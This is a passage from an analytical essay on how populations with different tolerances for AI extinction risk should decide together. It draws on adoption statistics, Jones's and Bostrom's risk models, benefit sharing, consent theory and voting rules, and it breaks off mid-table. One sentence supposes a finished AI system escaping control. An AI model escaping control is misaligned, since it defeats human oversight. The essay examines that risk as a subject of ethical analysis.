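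Microsoft tracks AI adoption in 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 14.1% in the Global South used AI in the second half of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, those shares had risen to 28.8% and 16.2%, and the United States was at 33.0%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese report on Microsoft's estimates. The gap between North and South grew from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, though use in the North stayed at about 1.8 times the level in the South.

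Many people could not use AI even if they wanted to. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics, which include electricity, an internet connection and a computing device. Price is another barrier. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) calculated that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries.

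AI computing capacity is more concentrated than AI use. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. Revenue is harder to trace. Dennis and colleagues think it plausible that most of the proceeds will go to people in the few countries that dominate the industry, but they give no figures by country.

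All these figures describe today's products, so they are only weak evidence about who would gain from a far more capable system. A farmer who has never opened a chatbot could benefit from a malaria vaccine that researchers designed with AI, and a heavy user could lose her job to AI.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculated how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In his simpler model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. Jones says he made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off.

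Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

*δv*(*c*) ≤ *g*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists typically value a year of an American's life at around $250,000, so *v* is about 6 today. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, society should start using AI and stop when *v* reaches 10.

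How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses the utility function

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*),

which becomes *ū* + log *c* when *γ* is 1. Death has a utility of zero, and *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When *γ* is 2 or 3, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and nobody's well-being can exceed *ū*, however rich they become.

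If American consumption today is set at 1 and utility is logarithmic, *v* is 6 + log *c*. It reaches the stopping point of 10 when log *c* is 4 and people are about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. When *γ* is 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. When *γ* is 3, it should accept about 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start under any of the three values of *γ*, because *g*/*δ* is then 5 and a year of life is already worth 6.

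In Jones's richer model, society faces the whole risk of extinction at once, and if it survives, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁, where *U*₀ is the value of the future without AI and *U*₁ is its value if AI succeeds. This equals the acceptance threshold *b*/(*b* + *L*), because the benefit *b* is *U*₁ − *U*₀ and the loss *L* is *U*₀. Jones also considered AI that brings infinite consumption immediately, and AI that halves the death rate as well as speeding up growth.

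| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If utility is exactly logarithmic, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that many economists prefer values of *γ* above 1, which is a reason to take the lower rows more seriously. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

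### Why richer people should accept less

The value of a year of life rises with consumption, so a richer person needs faster growth to justify the same risk. The table below applies the simpler model to people with different incomes, assuming *γ* = 2 and a yearly risk of 1%.

| Consumption compared with the US average | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Growth that would justify starting | Total risk worth accepting for 10% growth |
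|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | 2.5% a year | 11% |
| Equal | 6 | 6% a year | 4% |
| Double | 13 | 13% a year | None |

A low figure in the second column mostly reflects how much more a poorer person gains from extra consumption, not a much lower value of their life. In this example, a 1% rise in consumption does the poorer person twice as much good as it does the average American, while a year of life has a utility of 5 for the poorer person and 6 for the average American.

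Survey evidence only partly fits Jones's argument. In the Ipsos survey, richer people within countries were the least nervous about AI. This doesn't refute the argument, because how nervous people are about AI is different from how much risk they would accept.

The model also assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate, but poverty raises the risk worth taking only for people who share in the growth. If AI added only 2% a year to growth in a country with half the American level of consumption, its people should refuse a yearly risk of 1%, just as the richest people should.

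### Longer lives and the case for speed

Longer life changes Jones's results because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A millionaire may have little use for a second million, but a cure for her cancer would protect the life that extinction would take. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from 1.9% to 26.5% even with *γ* at 3.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning much further. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will die of something without better medicine. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at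 once lengthens life on average when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below about 97%.

Waiting could make AI safer, but people would die during the wait. Suppose that a ten-year delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, a trade-off that 80% of Australians in Noetel's survey favoured. Launching now gives an expected 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 years of life. With an average of 40 years left, about 22% of people would die during the delay, and expected life would fall to roughly 1,090 years. Even so, the best plan in many of Bostrom's scenarios is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, because safety researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system.

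Ordinary people seem to accept less risk than Bostrom's arithmetic would justify. By that arithmetic, a person with 40 years left could accept a risk of up to one in three to gain another 20, but half of the Australians surveyed refused a 1% risk for 20 extra years and an end to climate change. They may have been thinking of more than their own lifespans. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and he acknowledges that counting future generations could change the conclusion.

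He argues that people who are old, ill or poor should want superintelligence sooner than others do, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore favour an earlier launch. Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he reaches 65, disagrees. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent.

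Bostrom leaves aside whether citizens of the leading countries would benefit more. Suppose a poor person has only a 1% chance of ever getting the treatment. Her expected lifespan if AI succeeds is 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40, or 53.6 years, which would still justify a 25% risk. That result depends on treating 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Access matters a great deal for anyone who doesn't value extreme longevity so highly. If she thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40, the highest risk worth accepting would be 50% with certain access and about 1% with a 1% chance of access.

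### The argument from need

Some people conclude that poor countries need growth most, and that others should respect their higher tolerance for the risk that comes with it. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*). It would be strange for well-off people to veto a project that could end such poverty and call this caution on everyone's behalf.

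The most secure premise of this argument is that extra income does more good for the poor. It is less certain that AI would bring them that income. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy. If machines can cheaply do the work that factory and call-centre workers do now, a country could lose its main source of export earnings.

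The argument also assumes that growth requires the dangerous kind of AI. Dennis and colleagues suggest that narrow applications in health care and farming could help poor countries with less danger of misuse. In the hypothetical Country B, people would gain 25 units from an advanced system and lose 100 in a catastrophe. If safer technology could give them 15 units, the advanced system would add only 10, and a catastrophe would leave them 115 worse off. Their threshold would fall from 20% to 10/125, or 8%.

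No one has shown that people in poor countries are more tolerant of catastrophic risk, either. The only survey that appears to have measured tolerance directly covered Australia, and the evidence for optimism in Brazil and Indonesia varies by pollster. In the hypothetical example, Country C is poor and has the lowest threshold because it expects almost no benefit. If a careful study found high tolerance in a poor population, and AI were that population's best route out of poverty, the argument from need would be strong.

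### The objection from deprivation

One objection is that a choice made in desperation deserves less weight. If Country B would refuse the gamble once its people had clean water and enough food, its acceptance may reflect its poverty more than its values.

In Jones's model, people accept less risk as they grow richer, which supports the first step. But circumstances shape every choice of this kind. Bostrom's heart patient chooses surgery only because she is ill, and no doctor would ignore her decision for that reason. Country A may likewise be cautious partly because its people already live well without advanced AI. Anyone who discounts Country B's tolerance because of its poverty needs a reason not to discount A's caution because of its wealth.

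Injustice might be a reason to discount B's tolerance for risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not discuss risk tolerance, but they argue that rich countries and companies help to keep others poor, for example through unequal trade rules. Suppose the patient's surgeon has a safe pill and refuses to give it to her. She may be right to choose the operation, but her choice doesn't justify withholding the pill. In the same way, B's willingness to gamble doesn't excuse a rich country that could have offered it a safer way out of poverty. The proper remedy is to offer B that alternative and ask again. A body that ignored B's tolerance while leaving its people poor would deprive them of both the growth and a say in the decision.

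The promised benefits may also never arrive. Let *r* be the chance that they reach B if there is no catastrophe. The threshold becomes

*rb*/(*rb* + *L*).

If *r* is one half, B's threshold falls from 20% to about 11%. If the risk is 2%, as B estimates, the project is worth accepting when the promise has at least an 8% chance of coming true. If the risk is 10%, as A estimates, that chance must be at least 44%.

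Doubt is reasonable, since only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. But doubt about a promise is a reason to correct *r*, not to give less weight to the people who believe the promise. If they have already allowed for broken promises, an official who also discounts their risk tolerance counts the same doubt twice.

### Benefit sharing as compensation

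Country C would accept a 2% risk if its benefit rose from 1 unit per person to 2.04, because 2.04/102.04 is 2%. C has one billion people and B has three billion, so B could cover the difference by giving up about 0.35 of its 25 units per person, assuming a unit is worth the same everywhere.

Compensating Country A would be harder to defend. Its people believe the risk is 10%, so they would need a benefit of 11.1 units instead of 5. To provide it, B would have to give up about 2 units per person, and a poorer country would be paying a richer one. If both countries accept A's estimate of the risk, B would do better to spend the money on making the system safer.

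Proposals for benefit sharing differ in what they would transfer. Dennis and colleagues describe how governments could pool computing power, much as European countries pool resources for physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries. Camelli and de Mooij propose a UN framework that would combine shared computing with regional training centres and a voluntary trust fund. Computing power lets people build systems for their own languages and needs, but it is of little use without trained staff and reliable electricity.

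Access to finished models is cheaper to provide. Companies could charge less in poor countries, governments could subsidise subscriptions, and developers could publish models for anyone to download. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, presents China's open models as an international public good, but argues that poor countries need to build their own capacity to avoid a new dependence on foreign technology.

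Money is the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend it on vaccines or schools. Under a *windfall clause*, an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. The promise is easier to make before the company has the money, but a promise made that early is also easier to abandon. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap, according to Dennis and colleagues. Governments could instead tax AI profits and pay the proceeds into a global fund, though voters at home might object.

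### Whether any payment can compensate for extinction

Compensation usually follows harm, but nobody would be left to receive it after extinction, so a payment can only reward people for bearing the risk. Payment in advance would be more credible. C would accept the 2% risk in return for about 1.02 units now, which its people would have enjoyed even if the catastrophe happened later. A promise of 1.04 units after success would be worth almost the same if C were sure to receive it, but half as much if there were an even chance that the company or government would break its word.

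Money can also justify only a limited risk. In Jones's more detailed model, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of no more than 7.1% for people at American living standards when *γ* is 2, and 2.6% when *γ* is 3. For people at half the American level, the limit with *γ* at 2 would be about 14%. A large gain in life expectancy might justify a higher risk. No compensation of any kind could persuade someone who rejects every risk of extinction, or reach the future generations who would never exist.

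Another difficulty is that poor countries may already have a right to some of the benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to gain materially from advanced technology. Their grounds include human rights, the unfairness of letting birthplace determine who gains, and humanity's shared contribution to knowledge. They mention payment for imposed risk as a separate possible ground. If they are right, a company that offers C its fair share for accepting the risk is like an employer who offers overdue wages for dangerous work. Any compensation for the risk would have to be in addition to that share.

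### Whether wider access adds to the risk

Some ways of sharing AI could increase the danger they are meant to compensate for. Giving more people capable models increases the number who could misuse them, and developers cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. Dennis and colleagues also warn that helping new competitors could pressure companies to cut back on safety testing.

Even a small increase in risk can outweigh the benefit. Suppose giving C access to advanced models provides the extra 1.04 units per person but raises the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 2.5%. C would then need 2.56 units instead of 2.04, so it would still refuse. If all three countries start with a 2% risk, their people would lose about 2.9 billion units in expectation from the added danger, nearly three times what C gained. Sharing would do more good than harm overall only if it raised the risk by less than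 about 0.18 percentage points.

The danger depends on the form of sharing. Cash and finished medicines add little risk. Access through a company's servers adds more, but the company can monitor it and cut off people who misuse it. Sharing can also make everyone safer, for instance by helping poor countries detect epidemics or defend their computers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes benefit sharing as an incentive for countries without leading developers to join a safety treaty, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty offers access to civilian technology in return for restraint.

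Control over access also gives the supplier power. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to depend on a foreign model for public services, and that the supplier could then threaten to withdraw it unless the country adopted certain policies. If C's hospitals ran on such a model, its government might be unable to object when the developer announced a more dangerous one.

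## Whether one population may expose another to catastrophe without its consent

A government has not consented to the danger of an AI system if it is afraid to object because its hospitals depend on the developer. Most people have never had a chance to object. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge with a family in the back seat. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Altman, Häggström writes, has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives his company's models might endanger.

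Häggström's complaint suggests an argument for a veto:

1. People have a claim not to face a serious risk from other people's actions unless they consent to it.
2. Developing advanced AI exposes everyone to such a risk.
3. Not everyone has consented.
4. Therefore nobody may develop advanced AI until everyone has consented.

The conclusion follows only if the claim in the first premise is absolute. If something else can outweigh it, a lack of consent makes development harder to justify but does not rule it out.

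### Ordinary risks and the problem of paralysis

People who drive to work slightly raise the risk of death for others along their route without asking them. Airlines do the same to people who live under flight paths, and households that burn coal do it to their neighbours. If everyone could veto such risks, people would keep blocking each other's plans and produce what Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls "a society of stalemates". Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Decker uses it against critics of AI in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his view, they can hardly object to a risk of death for others without hypocrisy when they accept so many everyday acts that carry one.

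The first premise avoids this problem if it covers only serious risks, but then it needs a threshold for seriousness. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), doubted that the natural-rights tradition could set one. In that tradition, stealing even a single pin violates the owner's rights. A theory with no minimum size for harms that are certain has no obvious place to set a minimum for unlikely ones. Holm, in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), concludes that without a good account of the threshold, the problem seems fatal to any right against risk.

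But a vague boundary can still have clear cases on both sides. Häggström wouldn't object to an AI system with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, since he thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. At one in a million, the expected death toll would be 8,000. He takes that figure very seriously but won't forbid the risk on that basis alone, because decision theorists still dispute whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He puts the actual risk in double-digit percentages, and anyone who agrees with him doesn't need an exact threshold. The problem of paralysis rules out a veto over every risk, however small, but it doesn't make a 10% chance of extinction comparable to the risk of driving to work.

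The threshold might also differ from person to person. A researcher at Stockholm University argues that a right against risk is stronger for people who are more cautious, because their caution shows how much they value what the right protects. On that view, an Australian who refuses a 1% risk of catastrophe has a stronger claim than a neighbour who would accept it, and a cautious country has a stronger claim than a less cautious one. A government could then strengthen its claim by exaggerating its people's caution, and there are hardly any surveys of risk tolerance that could reveal the exaggeration.

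### Paying people to bear a risk

Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky act: forbid it, permit it if the person responsible compensates anyone who is harmed, or permit it if that person compensates everyone who faces the risk. Compensating only the victims is much cheaper to administer, and it works tolerably well for driving, where insurers pay injured pedestrians. Nozick observed that a rule permitting only compensated injuries in effect forbids injuries that nobody can compensate. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

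He also suggested that people could sell the right to collect compensation for their own deaths, and so benefit from it while alive. A buyer would pay up to the expected value, so a 1% chance of a $1 million payment would fetch at most $10,000. This too fails for extinction, because no investor would buy a claim that falls due only when there are no courts, banks or investors left.

That leaves payment in advance to everyone at risk, which, as the discussion of benefit sharing showed, can justify only a limited risk.

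Compensating people after the event has another fault, even when the victims survive. Nozick imagined a man who hears that someone may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if it happens. The man would spend the month afraid, and he would get nothing for his fear if his arm was not broken. Many people already worry about AI, so they suffer this harm whether or not a catastrophe happens. But fear is a poor measure of who has a complaint. Many adults in Malawi are no safer from an AI catastrophe than people who worry about one, but they can hardly fear it because they have never heard of AI tools.

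According to *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that some risks harm people, whether or not they fear them, by leaving them too few safe options from which to plan their lives. He compares imposing a risk to laying traps where someone might walk. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, finds the comparison unconvincing because a risk that never materialises doesn't close off any option in the way a trap does.

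Oberdiek's account suits catastrophic risk because the loss of safety occurs now and doesn't depend on anyone surviving. It also fits the global scale, because nobody can move to a place without traps. But a 2% chance that everyone dies affects every plan equally. A farmer deciding whether to plant maize or move to the city faces that chance either way, so it doesn't narrow her choice. The account condemns the risk only if an option must meet some absolute standard to count as safe, which brings back the question of where to set the threshold.

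### Fair exchange of risks

Hansson treats the claim against risk as a *prima facie* right, one that holds unless something overrides it. He then looks for a rule to determine when it is overridden. The simplest rule permits any risk outweighed by its total benefit. In the three-country example, this would allow the AI system even if Country A were right that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A would lose 5.5 billion units in expectation and C 9.1 billion, but B would gain 37.5 billion. Hansson rejects this rule because it lets a gain for one person justify endangering another.

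The opposite rule permits a risk only if it brings a greater benefit to the person who bears it. That would end almost all road traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. I may drive past your house if you may drive past mine. A town may accept fumes from making products it never buys if another town accepts fumes from making the products it does buy. His final rule is that a person may be exposed to a risk only if the exposure is "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her ...". The word "equitable" rules out a system in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.

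Country C has little to exchange. Its people would bear the same chance of catastrophe as everyone else, but they have no leading AI developer and impose no comparable risk on others. Letting C build its own system would make matters worse. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations ran an independent 0.1% risk of global catastrophe, the combined risk would be

1 − 0.999^193 ≈ 18%.

Drivers can exchange risks because the total danger to each of them is small and society carries on after a crash. It also helps that road deaths are numerous enough to be predictable. In Hansson's example, a region expects 300 deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, so the law will almost certainly save about 100 people. Chance evens out over many accidents, but it can't even out over a nuclear war or any other event that happens once and leaves no later events to average over.

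Exposing C to AI risk could be defended as one part of a bargain with richer countries that is good for C overall because it brings benefits such as vaccines and trade. Hansson's rule allows this defense, but it requires a reason why the people of C in particular should face the risk, not just a general claim that the risk is worth taking for humanity. A defender of the bargain would have to show that C gets a fair share of its advantages. Even then, children would be a problem because, as Nozick pointed out, a child killed by other people's risky activities never gets a turn to impose risks in return. A global catastrophe would do this to every child alive.

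### Judging a risk by each person's prospects

*Contractualism* holds that an act is right if people can justify it to each individual. It compares individuals' complaints one by one, so no number of headaches can outweigh a single death. When the outcome is uncertain, contractualists can judge complaints *ex post*, by what actually happens to people, or *ex ante*, by their prospects beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains and criticises an ex ante version by the philosopher Johann Frick.

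In Frick's central example, a virus will kill one million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick would choose it, although about 1,000 children would die, because it gives each child the best prospects. An ex post contractualist would choose the safe vaccine, because some child will almost certainly die from the risky one, and her complaint is stronger than a child's complaint about a paralysed leg.

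If the risky vaccine instead had a single 0.1% chance of killing all one million children together, each child's prospects would still be worth 9.99, so it would still pass Frick's test. The ex post objection would be weaker, because there would be a 99.9% chance that nobody died. Neither the test nor the objection accounts for what many people find worst about extinction, which is that nobody would be left. Accounting for that requires considering more than the complaints of individuals.

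The vaccine example is also easier than AI because one choice is best for every child. When people's interests conflict, Frick's approach chooses the option to which the strongest individual complaint is weakest. If the AI system goes ahead, each person in Country C has an expected loss of 100*p* − (1 − *p*), or 101*p* − 1. If it does not, each person in Country B misses an expected gain of 25(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 25 − 125*p*. The two complaints are equal when

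226*p* = 26, so *p* ≈ 11.5%.

At any lower risk, B's complaint is stronger, and the system may go ahead over C's objection. C therefore has no veto here under a theory built on justification to each person, even though C's people would be worse off. Adding up everyone's gains and losses would permit the system up to a risk of 13.9%, which is not much higher. This fits a dilemma James describes in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If contractualists judge by outcomes, they struggle to justify the risks of most public policy, and if they judge by prospects, it becomes unclear how they differ from cost-benefit analysts.

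Rüger objects that Frick's view lets ignorance weaken people's claims. He imagines a villain who will either shoot one hostage dead or injure 25 others fairly mildly. If everyone knows who would die, her complaint is the strongest, and on Frick's view she should be saved. If nobody knows which of the 26 hostages would die, each has only a 1 in 26 chance of dying, and Frick's view implies that the villain should be left to shoot. Extinction has no unknown victim, since everyone dies, but a lesser catastrophe might, such as an epidemic that mostly killed people in countries with few hospitals. On Frick's view, a developer who never investigated who would die would face weaker complaints than one who did.

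*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for lack of knowledge. This would make the theory very hard to apply to AI, because a finished system may already be certain to escape control in some situation its users will eventually create, or certain not to. Nobody would then know whether people's complaints had full strength or none.

### Whether AI developers impose the risk

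The second premise depends partly on how dangerous AI is, which experts dispute. Oberdiek would judge a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use, so neither a developer's confidence nor a population's dread would settle the matter. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. He recalls that in 1945 physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable", and the test went ahead anyway. Ignition later turned out to be impossible, but on the evidence they had at the time, the people in charge had exposed everyone else to a possible catastrophe.

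A company might answer that its own contribution is negligible, since rivals would build the same system anyway. If every company may say this, no single company imposes the risk, although everyone faces it. The premise therefore fits the developers as a group better than any one of them. Risks also add up across successive models. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a risk of up to 2% from continued AI development as a whole. If developers instead accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would be more likely than not to have died out after 35 releases, so anyone asked to consent would need to know the total risk.

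Aaronson accepts a 2% risk from AI because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Suppose those dangers carry a 5% chance of extinction without AI and 2% with it. Adding a 2% risk from AI itself gives a total of 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%, so people would be safer with AI. That would be a strong reason to consent, but their consent would still be necessary, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling adult even if the operation would improve her chances.

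### What could count as consent

People who use a chatbot have agreed to its terms, but deleting the app doesn't reduce their exposure to a catastrophe. According to Häggström, Hansson objects to applying the term "informed consent" to any procedure that "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". No user can opt out of a global risk, and most people haven't even chosen to use AI. The argument that people who accept the benefits of AI should bear a fair share of its risks wouldn't cover those who get almost no benefit. Nozick also rejected a general principle of this kind, which he traced to the legal philosopher Herbert Hart.

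Favourable survey answers are even weaker evidence of consent. Someone who tells Gallup that AI makes her happy has not agreed to a risk that the interviewer never mentioned, and she cannot consent for others. Up to half of the Australians in Noetel's survey might accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, but their acceptance does not bind those who refused. Most disagreement about AI is between people in the same country, so a single decision for a whole population would override many people in it.

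The United States has most of the leading AI developers, but also the highest share of worried people in Gallup's survey. Nigerians and Indians seem considerably more hopeful. So it would be wrong to describe AI as something willing rich countries are imposing on reluctant poor ones. If favourable survey answers counted as consent, American companies would have more consent from Nigerians than from Americans.

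A government's consent has more authority, because governments routinely accept risks for their citizens, such as those of a nuclear power station. For that consent to be valid, the government would have to know the danger and be free to refuse. Whether it represented its people is a separate question. Häggström thinks individual consent is unworkable for projects of this scale and asks for democratic consent instead. By this he means elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and well-informed voters, which he said in August 2025 did not exist. Even an ideal American election would give the consent of only about 4% of the world's population.

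Some philosophers appeal to what people would agree to under fair conditions, without knowing what place in society they would have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts two well-known versions. John Harsanyi's participants know how many people hold each position, and they choose the arrangement with the best expected result. In the three-country example, with a 10% risk, that result is

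(−5.5 + 3 × 12.5 − 9.1)/5 ≈ +4.6,

so they would accept the system. John Rawls's participants know no probabilities and choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. The worst position is in Country C, whose people lose 9.1 units each if the system goes ahead and nothing if it does not, so they would refuse. Hansson notes that when people agree only because they all follow the same decision rule, the rule has settled the matter and the agreement adds nothing. Real populations disagree about exactly this, and people who would have said yes have still not been asked.

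The third premise is therefore true under any ordinary meaning of consent. The argument's weak point is its requirement that everyone agree, which would let any one person stop the project for everyone else.

### When a veto withholds medicine and growth

Suppose Country C blocks the system, and a woman in Country B dies of a cancer it would have cured. She did not consent to C's decision, just as C's people did not consent to the risk of B building the system. If everyone could veto whatever left them worse off, both building the system and banning it would be impermissible. A defender of the veto therefore needs to show that imposing a risk is morally worse than withholding a benefit.

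Ordinary morality offers some support. Most people would judge someone who poisons a hospital's patients far more harshly than someone who declines to fund the hospital. Nozick thought it obvious that people who live near a factory may stop it from using a dangerous process and need not compensate the owner for lost profit. By the same reasoning, B's people have no right to a cure if producing it puts everyone else in danger.

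But C is interfering, not just declining to help, because C stops the developer from supplying the cure to the patient when both are willing. Interference needs a justification such as self-defence, which is convincing against a 10% chance of death but far-fetched against a one-in-a-billion chance.

Nozick also thought that people who ban an activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to those they restrict. His example is a person with epilepsy who is banned from driving, which is a serious disadvantage in a society built around cars, even though they might never have hurt anyone. The people made safer by the ban should compensate for that disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis, but not for everything the driver might have gained. If the same principle holds between countries, A and C would not owe B the full 22.5 units per person that its people expected from AI, but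 they might owe B's patients access to the treatments that people in A already have. This duty would matter in practice because the more worried countries are often richer.

The smaller the risk, the more heavily imposed losses must count for C's complaint to outweigh B's. Suppose an expected loss that others impose counts *w* times as much as a withheld gain of the same size, and we compare the strongest individual complaints, as Frick does. At a 2% risk, C's complaint is 1.02 units and B's is 22.5, so C's prevails only if *w* is more than 22. At 10%, the complaints are 9.1 and 12.5, so *w* only has to exceed 1.4. Someone who thinks imposing a loss is twice as bad as withholding a gain would side with C at any risk above about 8.3% and with B below it. Two people with the same moral view can therefore disagree about the veto if they estimate the risk differently.

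Withholding a benefit also seems easier to reverse, since people can build later what they refuse to build now. The refusal is still final for people who would die during the delay, but humanity as a whole could correct a mistaken refusal and could not undo its own extinction. This is a stronger argument for a refusal that lapses once developers meet a stated safety standard than for a permanent veto.

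## Rules for combining different tolerances into one decision

If countries reject a veto but do not agree on another rule, the decision falls to whoever can build the system and most wants to. In the three-country example, that is Country B. Its people expect to gain, so it builds the system even though A and C refuse.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several laboratories each estimate whether a project would do more good than harm, and any of them can carry it out alone. Their errors may cancel out on average, but the project goes ahead even if only the most optimistic laboratory approves, and that laboratory is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that too many risky projects will therefore go ahead, even when everyone has the same values and wants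 what is best for humanity.

In their model, each estimate equals the project's true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one of *N* laboratories makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84^*N*,

which is about 50% for four laboratories and 82% for ten. Australia's rabbits are a historical example. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought in 1859 that a few would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

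One remedy is for each laboratory to demand a wider margin before acting. In a version of the model with four laboratories, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 1, not just above zero. Another is for the laboratories to vote. With five laboratories and a true value of −1, there is a 58% chance that at least one is wrong, but only a 3% chance that a majority is.

The same calculation counts against vetoes. If a project's true value is +1 and any of four laboratories can block it, there is again a 50% chance that at least one will block it by mistake. Giving every country a veto would therefore change the problem from too many risky projects going ahead to too many worthwhile ones being refused.

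The model assumes that errors are independent, but AI developers read the same research and face similar commercial pressures. Shared errors make an outlier less likely, but they also make a majority vote a weaker safeguard. Country B may not be making an error, since its people would benefit at any risk up to 20%. In that case, a vote could settle the conflict of interests but wouldn't show that the losing side was mistaken.

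### Four rules and one example

The strictest rule allows a project only if every country would accept it. Country C's threshold of 1.0% is below the lowest estimate of the danger, so this rule blocks the system. One vote per country also blocks it, by two to one. One vote per person allows it, by three billion to two billion, because Country B has 60% of the people.

A fourth rule adds up everyone's expected gains and losses, using each country's own estimate of the danger. In billions of units, the total is

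−5.5 + 67.5 − 1.02 ≈ +61,

so the system goes ahead. But this sum assigns the same catastrophe a probability of 10% when it counts A's losses and 2% when it counts B's and C's, and at most one of those figures can be right.

The countries could instead *pool* their beliefs into a single estimate. An average weighted by population gives

(1 × 10% + 3 × 2% + 1 × 2%)/5 = 3.6%.

At that risk, each person has an expected gain of 1.2 units in A (0.964 × 5 − 3.6) and 20.5 in B, and an expected loss of 2.6 in C. Country A now accepts, so the vote by country reverses.

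| Rule | Each country uses its own estimate | All use the pooled 3.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Every country must accept | Blocked | Blocked |
| One vote per country | Blocked, 2 to 1 | Allowed, 2 to 1 |
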